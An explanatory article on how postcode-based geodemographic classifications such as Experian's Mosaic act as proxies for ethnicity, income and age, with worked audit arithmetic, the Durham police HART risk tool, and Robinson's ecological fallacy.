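# Postcode classifications as proxies for ethnicity, income and age, and fairness audits of AI systems that never see protected characteristics

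## Area codes, protected characteristics and fairness audits

Postal services use postcodes to sort and deliver mail, but companies and public bodies also use them to estimate things about the people who live at those addresses. People of similar ethnicity, income and age often live near one another, so a postcode can indicate who probably lives there. Commercial schemes such as Experian's Mosaic sort postcodes into types on this basis. A company can therefore keep ethnicity out of its computer models, and the models may still treat ethnic groups differently because they use addresses. A fairness audit examines whether a system's decisions differ between groups of people, but here the auditor has to look for those differences without a record of who belongs to which group.

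Suppose a car insurer sets each customer's premium from their claims record and postcode, and has never asked for their ethnicity. It charges more in postcodes where past claims have cost more. A regulator asks an auditor whether the insurer treats ethnic groups alike. The insurer replies that it could hardly treat them differently, since it does not know who belongs to which group. The auditor has only the insurer's files, and cannot confirm or refute the reply from them.

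Discrimination law restricts decisions based on protected characteristics, which are personal attributes such as ethnicity, sex and age. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, points out that most non-discrimination statutes apply only to these characteristics. Income is seldom one of them, although a postcode may reveal income as readily as it reveals ethnicity. A proxy is a variable that carries information about a protected characteristic without naming it. The postcode is the usual example, but a surname or a school can also be a proxy. Zuiderveen Borgesius counts proxies among the ways an AI system can discriminate without anyone intending it.

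The insurer's defence rests on unawareness, the practice of leaving protected characteristics out of a model's inputs in the hope of making it fair. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this deliberate omission from cases where the information is missing because the law restricts its collection or people decline to give it. The two often occur together, but a firm could record ethnicity in a monitoring file that its pricing model never sees, and an auditor could then check the prices against that file. The insurer in the example has no such file, which is why the auditor cannot make this check.

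The auditor can get area-level data, which describe a place as a whole, such as the share of its residents in an ethnic group. Inferring a person's characteristics from these data is risky. If three quarters of a neighbourhood belong to one group, any particular policyholder there may belong to another, and the people who buy this insurer's policies may not resemble their neighbours. Statisticians use the term "ecological fallacy" for the mistake of inferring a fact about an individual, or a relation between individuals, from figures for groups or areas.

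### How many people share a code

How much an area figure reveals about one resident depends partly on how many people it averages over, and area units vary enormously in population.

A British postcode identifies addresses rather than territory. According to the code list *postcodetypevalue* from Ordnance Survey, the national mapping agency, an ordinary postcode covers a group of delivery points, while a "large user" postcode belongs to a single address with a lot of mail or a PO box. The Office for National Statistics' *NHS Postcode Directory User Guide* (2026) reports 1,797,957 live postcodes in the United Kingdom, including large users.

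The smallest area for which the Office for National Statistics (ONS) produces census statistics in England and Wales is the output area, which contains very roughly as many households as three to seventeen average postcodes. So an ethnicity figure attached to a postcode may describe several hundred people in the surrounding streets. Matching postcodes to output areas is also approximate. The ONS reduces each postcode to one point, normally the address nearest the average position of all its addresses, and assigns the postcode to the output area containing that point. If a postcode straddles a boundary, some residents get the figures for the area next door. The ONS also publishes less detail for small areas than for large ones, to stop anyone identifying individuals.

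American ZIP codes are much coarser. According to the Census Bureau's *ZIP Code Tabulation Areas (ZCTAs)*, the postal service assigns them to delivery routes. Because a set of routes has no boundary, the Bureau builds approximate areas out of census blocks, giving each inhabited block the ZIP code that most of its addresses share. The U.S. Postal Service's *Postal Facts* (2024) lists 41,554 ZIP codes, while the Census Bureau's 2020 tallies have 33,642 of the approximate areas. Analysts who want smaller areas often use the block group, a subdivision of a census tract. The Census Bureau's *Block Groups for the 2020 Census* (2018) sets the permitted size of block groups, and the country has 239,780 of them. The average ZIP code population in the table below comes from *ZIP Code Facts & Stats* (2026), a data vendor's page based on the 2020 census.

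| Unit | Size | Source |
|---|---|---|
| UK postcode (ordinary) | 15 delivery points on average, never more than 100 | Ordnance Survey |
| Output area, England and Wales | 100 to 625 residents in 40 to 250 households, with a few exceptions such as large prisons | Office for National Statistics |
| Lower layer super output area (usually four or five output areas) | 1,000 to 3,000 residents | Office for National Statistics |
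| US block group | 600 to 3,000 people, or 240 to 1,200 housing units | Census Bureau |
| US ZIP code | 8,062 people on average | *ZIP Code Facts & Stats* |

A British postcode covers a few dozen people and a ZIP code several thousand, so a finding about one cannot be assumed to hold for the other.

### What a fairness audit computes

Most audits compare groups. Wang and colleagues describe two common standards. Demographic parity requires equal rates of favourable decisions across groups, and equality of opportunity requires that qualified people have the same chance of a favourable decision whatever their group. An audit of an insurer would naturally compare the prices that each group is charged.

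Suppose, using invented numbers, that the insurer has 200 customers, 100 in group A and 100 in group B. Its formula charges everyone £480, plus £300 for a recent claim and £100 for an address in one of the more expensive postcodes. The formula doesn't use ethnicity.

| Customers | Premium | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No claim, cheaper postcode | £480 | 64 | 20 |
| No claim, dearer postcode | £580 | 16 | 30 |
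| Claim, cheaper postcode | £780 | 16 | 20 |
| Claim, dearer postcode | £880 | 4 | 30 |
| **Average premium** | | **£560** | **£690** |

The disparity is the difference in average outcome between the groups, whether or not anything justifies it. Here it is £690 − £560 = £130.

Part of that reflects claims. Half of group B has a recent claim and only a fifth of group A, and most people would let an insurer charge for claims. The conditional disparity is the difference that remains between people who are alike on the factors the auditor accepts as legitimate, so the auditor compares like with like:

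- Among customers without a claim, group A pays (64 × £480 + 16 × £580) ÷ 80 = £500 on average, and group B pays (20 × £480 + 30 × £580) ÷ 50 = £540.
- Among customers with a claim, the same sum gives £800 for group A and £840 for group B.

The conditional disparity is £40 in both cases. It comes entirely from the extra £100 charged in some postcodes, where 60% of group B lives but only 20% of group A, and 40% of £100 is £40. The other £90 of the overall disparity comes from the difference in claims. In real data, the two gaps are rarely equal. If the gap were £20 among people without a claim and £60 among people with one, the auditor would have to report both figures or a weighted average, which would depend on the weights chosen.

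The choice of legitimate factors matters more, and auditors cannot make it by calculation. If the auditor accepts the postcode as legitimate too, and compares only customers with the same claims record in the same kind of postcode, the conditional disparity falls to exactly zero, because the formula has no other inputs. An insurer that persuades its auditor to condition on every input will always pass, whatever the inputs are.

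The insurer's own file has only the row totals of the table's last two columns. The auditor sees 84 people paying £480, 46 paying £580, 36 paying £780 and 34 paying £880. Those totals fit the table above, but they fit equally well a population in which each group supplies half of every row, where the disparity and the conditional disparity are both zero. They also fit the table with the two groups swapped, where group A pays £130 more. The file contains no evidence for one of these over another, and neither would a file with a million customers.

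Some definitions of fairness can be applied without data on protected groups. One is individual fairness, which requires a model to give similar people similar predictions, and which Wang and colleagues regard as well suited to data without group labels. The result depends on how similarity is defined. The insurer charges people with the same record different prices depending on their address, so it fails if the definition ignores address and passes if the definition includes it. Neither result answers the regulator's question about ethnic groups.

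Area-level data can partly make up for not knowing each customer's group. Suppose the auditor learns that group B makes up one third of the people in the cheaper postcodes and three quarters in the more expensive ones, and that these shares also hold for the insurer's customers. The auditor can then count each customer in a cheaper postcode as one third of a group B member and each customer in a more expensive postcode as three quarters of one, and recompute the average prices. This gives £597.50 for group A and £652.50 for group B, a disparity of £55, when the true disparity is £130. The estimate is wrong because the method assumes that neighbours from different groups claim equally often, and in this example they do not. The estimates of the conditional disparity are much more accurate, at about £38 for customers without a claim and £42 for those with one, because only postcode affects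 the price once claims are equal. Wang and colleagues warn that a weak proxy can make a model's bias look smaller or larger than it is. This example also shows that the same proxy can work well for estimating one quantity and badly for another.

### Grading a guess about group membership

An auditor might instead guess a single group for each customer, for example by labelling everyone in a more expensive postcode as group B. The quality of such guesses can be measured in three ways.

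Precision is the share of people labelled as members of a group who really are members. Here the auditor labels 80 people as group B and 60 of them are, so precision is 75%.

Recall is the share of a group's members whom the guess places in that group. For group B, that is 60 of 100 members, or 60%.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a classifier ranks a random member of the group above a random non-member, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In the example, ranking more expensive postcodes above cheaper ones gives an AUROC of 0.70.

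Precision depends heavily on how common the group is. If group B made up a tenth of the customers instead of half, with the same housing pattern, recall would stay at 60% and AUROC at 0.70, but precision would drop to 25%. Three of every four people whom the auditor labelled as group B would not be in it. For small ethnic minorities, AUROC can therefore be respectable even when most of the people labelled as belonging to the minority do not.

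### Recoverable, encoded, used

People who worry that a model "knows" someone's ethnicity may mean any of three things, and each needs its own evidence.

Ethnicity is *recoverable* when someone can predict it from the inputs. It is recoverable from the insurer's file, where postcode alone predicts it with an AUROC of 0.70. Computer scientists call the underlying condition redundant encoding, meaning that the remaining inputs still contain information about the protected characteristic. This is a property of the data, whether or not the insurer has a model.

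A model *encodes* ethnicity when its internal state contains that information. For example, the insurer might replace its formula with a neural network, which turns addresses, vehicle details and shopping records into a price through several layers of intermediate numbers. The network encodes ethnicity if a researcher can read a customer's ethnic group from those numbers.

Ethnicity is *used* when the model's decisions depend on it. A researcher might show this by finding the pattern in the network that represents ethnic group, erasing only that pattern, and seeing the quotes change.

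None of these guarantees the next. A network could receive postcodes and learn to discard them, so that ethnicity could be predicted from its inputs but not from its internal state. It could also carry a pattern for ethnicity in a middle layer that the later layers do not use. A difference in average prices between groups shows that the inputs hold at least some information about group membership, but not that the model uses that information. In the worked example, moving to a cheaper postcode saves £100 for a member of either group.

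A postcode resembles a learned feature, a pattern that a model develops in training without anyone defining it. Either can stand for a group of people without naming them. But a postal service defined the postcode and anybody can look up who lives there, whereas a researcher has to find a learned feature before working out what it stands for. How far the similarity goes depends partly on how often guesses about one resident based on a postcode are right, and whether they are as good for income and age as for ethnicity. It also depends on whether a model trained without a protected attribute builds a substitute from the remaining inputs, and whether removing that substitute changes its decisions. Finally, it depends on whether an auditor without group data can compare areas or estimate each customer's ethnicity instead, and how wrong the results might be.

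## How a postcode classification is built, and its use in a police risk tool

A geodemographic classification sorts small areas or households into types by the characteristics of the people who live there. It also describes the people in each type, so a postcode can be used to infer what its residents are like.

The British schemes grew out of research in the 1970s, when Richard Webber classified neighbourhoods, including those of Liverpool, to understand patterns of urban poverty. Webber recounts in *Designing geodemographic classifications to meet contemporary business needs* (2004) that marketers came across the method almost by accident. Ken Baker, chief statistician at the British Market Research Bureau, used a classification of 16,500 wards and parishes to check that a consumer survey was recruiting people from each type of area in the right proportions. He compared what people in the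 different types of area bought only as an afterthought. The classification separated readers of *The Guardian* from readers of *The Daily Telegraph*, who look much alike by social grade. Baker and colleagues presented the results at a conference in 1979, and companies soon took up the idea.

Webber developed ACORN, the first commercial British system, at the company CACI, and later Mosaic at what is now Experian, which released it in 1986. *A Closer Look at Experian Big Data and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), by the civil liberties campaign group Big Brother Watch, gives this history. According to Webber, lenders and insurers were using such codes by 2004 to set credit limits, premiums and annuity rates.

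### Sorting areas into types

Commercial firms disclose little about how they build their classifications, so the Output Area Classification, which anyone can download, is a better guide to the method. The Office for National Statistics and the University of Leeds built the first version from the 2001 census, using 41 variables to give each output area one label. *Geodemographic Classification*, a university course workbook, explains the usual steps and includes code for repeating them on census data from Cambridgeshire and Peterborough.

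The analyst first chooses variables, such as age, ethnicity, household structure, occupation and qualifications, and turns counts into percentages so that areas with more residents do not dominate. If two variables are closely correlated, the analyst usually drops one, because keeping both would count nearly the same thing twice. The analyst then standardises each variable by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely it varies. Every variable then has the same spread, whatever its units.

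Most analysts then use k-means, a procedure that divides the areas into a number of clusters, k, chosen in advance. It looks for the division that makes this total as small as possible:

W = Σⱼ Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − mⱼ‖²

Here xᵢ is the list of standardised values for area i, mⱼ is the centre of cluster j, calculated as the average of its areas, and the inner sum runs over the areas in that cluster. W is the sum of squared distances between areas and the centres of their clusters. The computer starts with k provisional centres. It assigns each area to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its areas, and repeats these two steps until no area changes cluster.

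Four invented areas and two variables are enough to follow this by hand.

| Area | Households renting | People per household | Renting, standardised | Household size, standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 20% | 2.0 | −1.34 | −1 |
| Q | 30% | 3.0 | −0.45 | +1 |
| R | 40% | 2.0 | +0.45 | −1 |
| S | 50% | 3.0 | +1.34 | +1 |

With k = 2, the procedure starts with P and Q as the centres. The squared distance from R is 3.2 to P and 4.8 to Q, so R joins P. From S it is 11.2 to P and 3.2 to Q, so S joins Q. The centres then move to the midpoints of the two pairs. Each area's squared distance is now 0.8 to its own centre and at least 4 to the other, so no area changes cluster and the procedure stops, with W = 4 × 0.8 = 3.2. The clusters are small households (P and R) and large households (Q and S).

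This outcome depends on several choices. Without standardising, k-means would pair P with Q and R with S, because a difference of ten percentage points in renting would outweigh a difference of one person per household. The starting point also matters. If the computer starts from P and R, area Q is equally far from both, and if Q joins P, the procedure stops at the pairs PQ and RS with W = 4.8, although a better division exists. Analysts therefore run k-means from many starting points and keep the result with the lowest W. They can also give some variables more weight. Counting every squared difference in renting twice raises W to 6.4 for the household-size clusters but only to 5.6 for PQ and RS, so the best division is now by renting.

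The analyst also has to choose the number of clusters, and according to the workbook there is no right answer. The clusters should be internally similar, distinct from one another and roughly even in size, but these aims can conflict. The 2001 Output Area Classification had seven clusters at its top level. The version built from the 2011 census had eight "supergroups", divided into 26 groups and 76 subgroups.

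Location isn't one of the variables, so streets in Kent and Lancashire can belong to the same type. At this stage, a type is just a list of averages. The analyst reads the list, looks at a map and makes up a name, which should be short, memorable and not derogatory. A written portrait usually follows, which turns the averages into something like a typical household. This can easily lead to the ecological fallacy, as when a cluster in which 40% of homes hold large families is described as "large families".

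### Index scores

Classification firms usually describe a type by comparing it with the whole country. An index score is the share of people in the type who have some characteristic, divided by the national share and multiplied by 100. A score of 100 is average, and 200 means the characteristic is twice as common in the type as it is nationally.

Suppose the four areas have equal populations and make up the whole country, and that an ethnic minority forms 5% of residents in P, 35% in Q, 15% in R and 45% in S, or 25% overall. The minority makes up 10% of the small-household type, an index of 40, and 40% of the large-household type, an index of 160. The clustering used no data on ethnicity, but one type has four times the minority share of the other because household size varies with ethnicity. If the analyst gives renting double weight, the indices become 80 and 120. The weight given to housing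 variables therefore changes how much an area's type reveals about its residents' ethnicity, even though choosing that weight does not look like a decision about ethnicity.

A group can have a high index in a type and still be a small share of its residents. In the type with an index of 160, most residents do not belong to the minority. If a group makes up 2% of the country, an index of 400 means it makes up 8% of the type.

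Webber gives an example from the 1971 census that compares unemployment in each group with the Liverpool average for its class, instead of a national average. Professionals and managers on inner-city council estates had an index of 246, while unskilled workers in leafy suburbs had an index of 33. The city averages for the two classes were 2.8% and 18.4%, so the actual rates were about 6.9% and 6.1%. The two groups had very different scores but nearly the same chance of being out of work. Webber's point was that the neighbourhood improves a prediction even when the analyst already knows a person's class. That is a good reason for a company to buy the codes, and it also explains why a model might give a code weight even when it also has more personal information.

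### What goes into Mosaic

Mosaic uses different sources from the open classification. Webber describes how its designers used the electoral roll to infer things the census did not cover. Parents' taste in first names changes quickly, especially for girls, so a first name gives a fair estimate of age. The designers combined the name with a partner's name and the number of years at the address, then averaged the estimates for each postcode. They used surnames to infer ethnicity. Better-off Indian families in Britain tended to have different surnames from families who had migrated from rural areas, and the designers used the proportion of "high-status Asian surnames" to help create a type called "Asian Enterprise", common in the London boroughs of Harrow and Brent. They included ethnicity deliberately, whereas in the four-area example it came in through household size.

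Analysts set the weights partly through a form of training. They added up lifestyle questionnaire answers from as many as a million people by postcode, and gave these answers no weight in the clustering. They then tried different weights for the other variables and kept those that produced types whose residents differed most in lifestyle. For the UK version built after the 2001 census, this tuning raised the improvement over the previous version from 11.2% to 13.0%. Plain k-means has no outcome to predict, but this procedure makes lifestyle the outcome. If a variable linked to ethnicity helps to separate people by lifestyle, the tuning will give it more weight, even if the analysts don't intend this. Experian does not publish the full list of variables, the weights or the code, so outsiders can't check how far this happened.

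The list of sources had grown by the 2010s. Big Brother Watch's *Police use Experian Marketing Data for AI Custody Decisions* (2018) draws on a 2014 Experian presentation that mentions 850 million pieces of data on 50 million adults. The sources included:

- personal and family names linked to ethnicity
- census data, occupation and family composition
- child benefit, tax credits and income support
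- health data and school exam results
- gas and electricity consumption, and the ratio of gardens to buildings
- data from a property website and a pregnancy advice website.

Some of this information did not describe individuals. According to Big Brother Watch, the benefits data came by census area, so every household would be given its neighbourhood's rate of claiming. Which?'s *From property to pets* (2021) quotes Experian as saying that it collects "very little actual information about an individual" and that most of a person's marketing file is modelled. That may reassure people about privacy, but it also means that much of the file is guesswork.

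The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, examined Mosaic when it investigated Experian's marketing business. The ICO's *Enforcement Notice* (2020) describes Mosaic as a database that assigns types to postcodes and households, with 155 person types, 66 household types and 15 broad groups. Experian did not treat a type as personal data until it attached the type to a named individual's record. Experian appealed against the notice, which mainly concerned how openly the company handled people's data. According to the ICO (2024), a tribunal allowed much of the appeal in 2023, and a higher tribunal dismissed the ICO's own appeal in 2024.

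Experian announced the current version, Mosaic 8, in July 2025 (ExchangeWire, *Experian Maps UK's Changing Living Patterns*, 2025). It has 18 groups and 68 types. According to Experian's *What is Mosaic?*, 74% of the inputs are at household level, and the company says Mosaic can distinguish between neighbours in the same postcode. A household code like this differs from a postcode average, although both are often called "postcode classifications".

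The published group descriptions from the previous version give an idea of what a buyer learns. Leeds Observatory's *Introduction to Experian Mosaic customer segmentation*, on a site for Leeds City Council's data, covers all 15 groups, five of which appear below.

| Group | Age | Income | Ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior Security | Average 75 | Few high incomes, but most live in reasonable comfort | Not mentioned |
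| Vintage Value | Average 74 | Generally very low | Not mentioned |
| Urban Cohesion | School-age children to pensioners | Moderate | A significant proportion of South Asian origin |
| Rental Hubs | 18 to 35 | Varies from student to professional | Not mentioned |
| Municipal Tenants | Mostly working age | Can be particularly low | Not mentioned |

The portraits are most precise about age, describe income in words rather than figures, and mention ethnic origin for only one group. The two oldest groups are almost the same age but differ in money and housing. Some descriptions are index scores in other words. For example, Rental Hubs are "four times more likely than average" to rent privately, which is an index of 400. The portraits don't give the probability that a particular resident is South Asian or poor, which would require a comparison with people whose ethnicity and income are known.

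### The Durham risk tool

Durham Constabulary, a police force in north-east England, used Mosaic in its Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART), which helped officers decide what to do with people they had arrested. HART forecast whether, within two years, a suspect would commit a serious offence (high risk), only less serious offences (moderate risk) or none (low risk). Suspects forecast as moderate risk, but not those forecast as high risk, could join a rehabilitation programme called Checkpoint and avoid prosecution if they completed it.

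HART was a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. Each tree applies a series of tests to a suspect's data and assigns one of the three levels, and the level assigned by the most trees becomes the forecast. Geoffrey Barnes of the University of Cambridge and the force built HART's 509 trees from about 104,000 custody events between 2008 and 2012. *UK police are using AI to inform custodial decisions*, a WIRED UK article, reports that a 24-year-old man who later committed murder was rated high risk by 414 trees, moderate by 87 and low by 8.

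*Algorithmic Forecasting of Offender Dangerousness for Police Custody Officers* (Urwin, 2016), a Cambridge master's thesis by the Durham officer who led the project, gives the most detailed account of the inputs and lists all 34.

| Input | Number |
|---|---|
| Age and gender | 2 |
| Home area: first half of the postcode, and Mosaic code | 2 |
| The offence behind the current arrest | 3 |
| Age at first offence, overall and by type | 6 |
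| Earlier offences and years since the latest, by type | 18 |
| Earlier periods in custody | 2 |
| Number of police intelligence reports | 1 |

HART used age and gender as inputs, although both are protected characteristics. Unawareness applied only to ethnicity, which was not an input. The model's two area codes covered areas of very different sizes. One was the first half of the postcode, such as DH1, which covers a whole town or district, and the model distinguished the 25 most common in the county. The other was the Mosaic code, of which the model kept the 28 most common.

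Urwin tested HART on 14,882 custody events from 2013 that were not used to build it, and 62.8% of the forecasts were right. On the original data, 68.5% were right, compared with 48.5% if every forecast had been "moderate". The force considered missing a serious offender the worst mistake, so it deliberately made the model cautious, which produced many wrong high-risk forecasts. In the original data, 16.7% of events had a high-risk forecast and 8.1% had both that forecast and a later serious offence, so about 49% of high-risk forecasts were right. If an area code moved someone from moderate to high risk, they lost access to Checkpoint because of a forecast that was wrong about half the time.

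How often that happened is unclear. Urwin found a strong statistical relation between the first half of the postcode and HART's forecast, but the model could have produced it without relying on postcodes. If people arrested in some towns had longer criminal records, forecasts would differ between towns even with the postcode removed. Running HART with and without the area codes would have separated the two explanations, but Urwin's four research questions did not include that test.

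### Disclosure and withdrawal

The Durham team raised the problem of postcodes before any campaigner did. A 2017 draft of *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models* (2018), by Oswald, Grace, Urwin and Barnes, warned of a feedback loop. If police concentrate on areas with high forecasts, they will make more arrests there, and the next version of the model, trained on those arrests, will rate the same areas as dangerous. According to WIRED UK, the draft stated an aim to remove one of the two postcode predictors, and the force was removing the first half of the postcode.

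In April 2018 Big Brother Watch reported that the force had paid Experian £25,913 for Mosaic, and drew attention to the names of some of its types. "Asian Heritage" stood for extended families in cheap Victorian terraces who, if employed, generally had low-paid jobs in transport or food service. People in "Disconnected Youth" had typical names such as Liam and Chelsea. Urwin replied for the force that it had bought Mosaic to understand its communities better, that the Mosaic code was one variable in the initial model, and that a custody sergeant always made the final decision.

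Fourteen months later, Big Brother Watch (2019) reported, based on a freedom of information request, that Durham had dropped Mosaic less than three weeks after the disclosure. The group credits its own campaign, which is plausible given the timing, though the force was already revising its area inputs.

It is much less certain that "Asian Heritage" ever affected a forecast. According to Urwin, 97% of Durham's arrestees were white, and HART distinguished only the county's 28 most common Mosaic codes, which Urwin's appendix does not name. A type defined by South Asian neighbourhoods may well have been too rare there to be included, in which case HART would presumably have grouped it with other rare types. For most people HART assessed, the Mosaic code would have been a clue to income, age and housing. The Durham case is better evidence that a police model used a marketing company's guesses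 about poverty than that it discriminated by ethnicity.

No audit of HART's forecasts by ethnicity appears to have been published. Urwin compared risk groups by age, gender and criminal history. Barnes's preliminary follow-up, which Thompson (2022) describes in *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending*, compared the model with custody officers and found that HART was right 53.8% of the time and the officers 52.2%. The campaign group behind Fair Trials' *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police* obtained figures for 12,200 people and 22,265 assessments, with a breakdown only by risk level. (The three levels add up to 22,665, so at least one of these numbers is wrong.)

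A lack of data does not fully explain the missing audit. Urwin reported that 97% of arrestees were white, so somebody had recorded their ethnicity, even though the thesis lists no such field in the modelling data. In this respect Durham was better placed than the insurer with no ethnicity file, but it would have had few cases involving ethnic minorities. Three per cent of the 2013 events is about 450, spread over every ethnic minority, and only some of those would have had a high-risk forecast. An audit could have detected a large difference between white suspects and all others, but probably not a small one, or one that affected a single minority. According to Thompson, the force stopped using HART in September 2020 because of the resources needed to keep it up to date and properly overseen. Fair Trials says it was used until 2021.

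### Renaming the types

Experian changed the names of some types after the dispute. Big Brother Watch compared four of them.

| Old name | New name | Change in description |
|---|---|---|
| Asian Heritage | Large Family Living | "South Asian tradition" became "community identity" |
| Crowded Kaleidoscope | City Diversity | "Multi-cultural" and "overcrowded" went; "many nationalities" came in |
| Disconnected Youth | Youthful Endeavours | None |
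| Childcare Squeeze | Economical Families | Struggling to cover expenses became careful budgeting |

The group called the change cosmetic. The regulator's account is slightly different: Experian told the ICO that it had stopped using codes reflecting likely ethnic make-up for new sales in February 2019, after the Commissioner raised concerns. Experian may have withdrawn or rebuilt the types, or it may only have stopped selling them under the old labels and descriptions. Neither account shows which households were in each type before and after the change, so it is unclear which happened.

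Renaming a postcode type would make no difference to a model like HART if the same households stayed in it. A random forest receives the type as a category and uses differences in outcome between categories to divide suspects. It would make the same splits and predictions if the category were called "Asian Heritage", "Large Family Living" or "type 27". Removing surnames from the inputs and clustering again could change which households are grouped together, but types can still differ in ethnic make-up without any ethnic input, as the four invented areas did.

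People do read the names, however. A custody officer or council analyst who sees "Asian Heritage" next to an address may think differently about the person who lives there. The new name makes that less likely, but it also makes the proxy harder to spot. Anyone who read Experian's list of Mosaic types could see from the old name that one type was partly about ethnicity, whereas an auditor who sees only the new name would have to match the type's postcodes to census figures to find out.

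## How well an area code predicts one person's ethnicity, income and age

An auditor who matches postcodes to census figures risks committing the ecological fallacy, which the American sociologist W. S. Robinson demonstrated with data from the 1930 census.

Robinson (1950), in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, measured the correlation between race and illiteracy among the 97 million Americans aged ten and over. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no straight-line relation. Across the nine Census Bureau regions, the correlation between the Black share of the population and the illiterate share was 0.946. Across the 48 states it was 0.773, and among individuals it was only 0.203. About 16% of Black people and about 3% of white people were illiterate, so race was a weak guide to whether a particular person could read, even though the regional figures alone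 would have made it look nearly decisive.

Immigrants were more likely to be illiterate than people born in the country (a correlation of 0.118), but regions with more immigrants had less illiteracy (−0.619). Immigrants had settled mostly in regions where few people were illiterate.

Such contradictions are possible because area figures contain only totals. In New England, the census counted 76,000 Black residents and 244,000 illiterate people in a population of 6.7 million. Those totals are consistent with any number of illiterate Black residents from zero to 76,000. The true number was about 4,000. The insurer's file in the earlier example had the same defect.

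Robinson also worked out how the two kinds of correlation are related:

R = [r − w√(1 − a²)√(1 − b²)] ÷ ab

Here R is the correlation between areas, r is the correlation between individuals across the whole population, and w is the average correlation between individuals within an area. The numbers a and b measure how strongly each characteristic clusters by area, from 0, when every area has the same share, to 1, when everyone in an area is alike. Suppose r is 0.20, w is 0.15, and a and b are both 0.3. Then R is (0.20 − 0.15 × 0.91) ÷ 0.09, or about 0.71. R is much larger than r mainly because the formula divides by ab, which is only 0.09. R equals r only if the two characteristics are correlated at least as strongly within areas as in the whole population, and Robinson thought this almost never happened.

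A lender makes Robinson's mistake if it sees more defaults in postcodes with many members of group B and concludes that members of group B default more often. Using an area's composition to estimate one resident's group is safer. If 30% of a postcode's residents belong to group B, a resident picked at random has a 30% probability of belonging to it, as long as the figures are up to date. But that still leaves a lot of uncertainty about the resident's group, which more computing can't remove.

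### The limit on guessing from area alone

Take 1,000 people, of whom 200 belong to a minority, living in two areas.

| | Residents | Minority | Majority | Best guess | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area 1 | 200 | 100 | 100 | Either group | 100 |
| Area 2 | 800 | 100 | 700 | Majority | 700 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **200** | **800** | | **800** |

Residents of area 1 are four times as likely to belong to the minority as residents of area 2 (50% against 12.5%). Yet guessing each person's group from their area is right for at most 800 of the 1,000 people (80%), the same number as guessing that everyone belongs to the majority.

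In general, the best strategy is to guess the largest group in each area, which gives this accuracy:

Best accuracy = Σ (area's share of the population × share of its largest group)

A more powerful model cannot exceed this figure using area alone. Area improves the guesses only if different groups are largest in different areas. If 20 minority members in area 2 swapped homes with 20 majority members in area 1, the minority would make up 120 of area 1's 200 residents, and the best accuracy would rise to 84%.

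Smaller areas can also raise the limit. Suppose area 1 consists of two streets with 100 residents each, with 80 minority members in one street and 20 in the other. An analyst who knows each resident's street can make 860 correct guesses. Dividing areas further never lowers the limit, but it doesn't help if every street has the same mix of groups.

The size of the group also matters. Sociologists often measure segregation with the dissimilarity index, the share of one group that would have to move for both groups to be spread across areas in the same proportions. In the table it is 50% − 12.5% = 37.5%. If the minority grew to 800 people and half of them still lived in area 1, the index would be unchanged, but the best accuracy would be 1,100 out of 1,600, or 69%, compared with 50% from guessing the same group for everyone. The same degree of segregation therefore improves accuracy by 19 percentage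 points when the groups are equal in size, but not at all when one group is a fifth of the population.

Besides accuracy, AUROC and index scores also measure what area reveals. In the original table, ranking people by area gives an AUROC of 0.69, and area 1 has an index score of 250 for the minority. A surcharge in area 1 would raise the minority's average price more than the majority's.

Geodemographic types lose further detail, because the areas within a type also differ from one another. In *The diversity of diversity*, Voas and Williamson (2001) tested two classifications against 1991 census variables for districts, wards and the smaller enumeration districts of England and Wales. Most of the variation between areas remained within the types. Small areas differed in too many ways to be described by a few dimensions, and Voas and Williamson recommended building classifications for particular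 tasks. A company would predict income better with a classification designed for income than with a general-purpose one.

### Income

Official figures for England show the same limit. The UK government's *ID 2025 Research Report* (2025) ranks 33,755 lower layer super output areas by an Index of Multiple Deprivation (IMD), which combines income with employment, health, crime and other measures. The report counts people as income-deprived if they receive benefits and have an income below 70% of the median after housing costs.

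| Areas, by deprivation rank | Residents who are income-deprived |
|---|---|
| Most deprived fifth | 47.9% |
| Second fifth | 28.9% |
| Middle fifth | 18.5% |
| Fourth fifth | 12.5% |
| Least deprived fifth | 7.3% |
| All England | 23.2% |

People in the most deprived fifth of areas in England are more than six times as likely to be income-deprived as people in the least deprived fifth. Even in the most deprived fifth, fewer than half of residents are income-deprived, so the most accurate guess based on these five groups is "not income-deprived" for everybody, which is right 76.8% of the time. Guessing "income-deprived" for people in the most deprived tenth of areas, where the rate is 55.1%, raises accuracy to only about 77.8%. The five groups still rank people fairly well, with an AUROC of about 0.72. Nearly six in ten income-deprived people live outside the most deprived fifth.

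*Measuring Disadvantage* (Jerrim, 2021), a brief for the education charity the Sutton Trust, tested the area codes that universities use to decide which applicants should receive offers with lower grade requirements. The data covered 7,439 children in England whose parents had reported their income six times between the child's infancy and age 14. Jerrim compared each code with the family's long-run income and checked how well it identified the poorest fifth of children. POLAR and TUNDRA, two of the codes in the table, measure how many young people in an area go to university.

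| Measure | Unit | Correlation with long-run income | Low-income children missed | Other children wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACORN | Postcode, about 15 households | 0.54 | 24% | 31% |
| IMD | About 650 households | 0.48 | 27% | 30% |
| Output Area Classification | About 125 households | 0.41 | 27% | 32% |
| POLAR | About 7,500 people | 0.38 | 39% | 48% |
| TUNDRA | About 7,500 people | 0.30 | 52% | 42% |
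| Family's own income in one year | Household | 0.81 | 14% | 21% |

The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one quantity that its straight-line relation with the other explains. For ACORN, the best of the area codes, that share is 29%.

Most children are not in the poorest fifth, so even moderate error rates produce more wrong flags than right ones. Of 1,000 children, 200 are in that fifth. ACORN flags 152 of them and wrongly flags 248 of the other 800, so only 38% of the flagged children are poor. It classifies 70% of all children correctly, which is worse than the 80% an analyst would get by flagging nobody. (The brief sometimes describes the rate of wrong flags as a share of the flagged children, but its figures for how many children each code flags fit a share of the children who aren't poor much better.) Jerrim chose most of the cut-offs to keep both kinds of error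 low, which sacrifices some overall accuracy but makes sense for a university that wants to find poor applicants.

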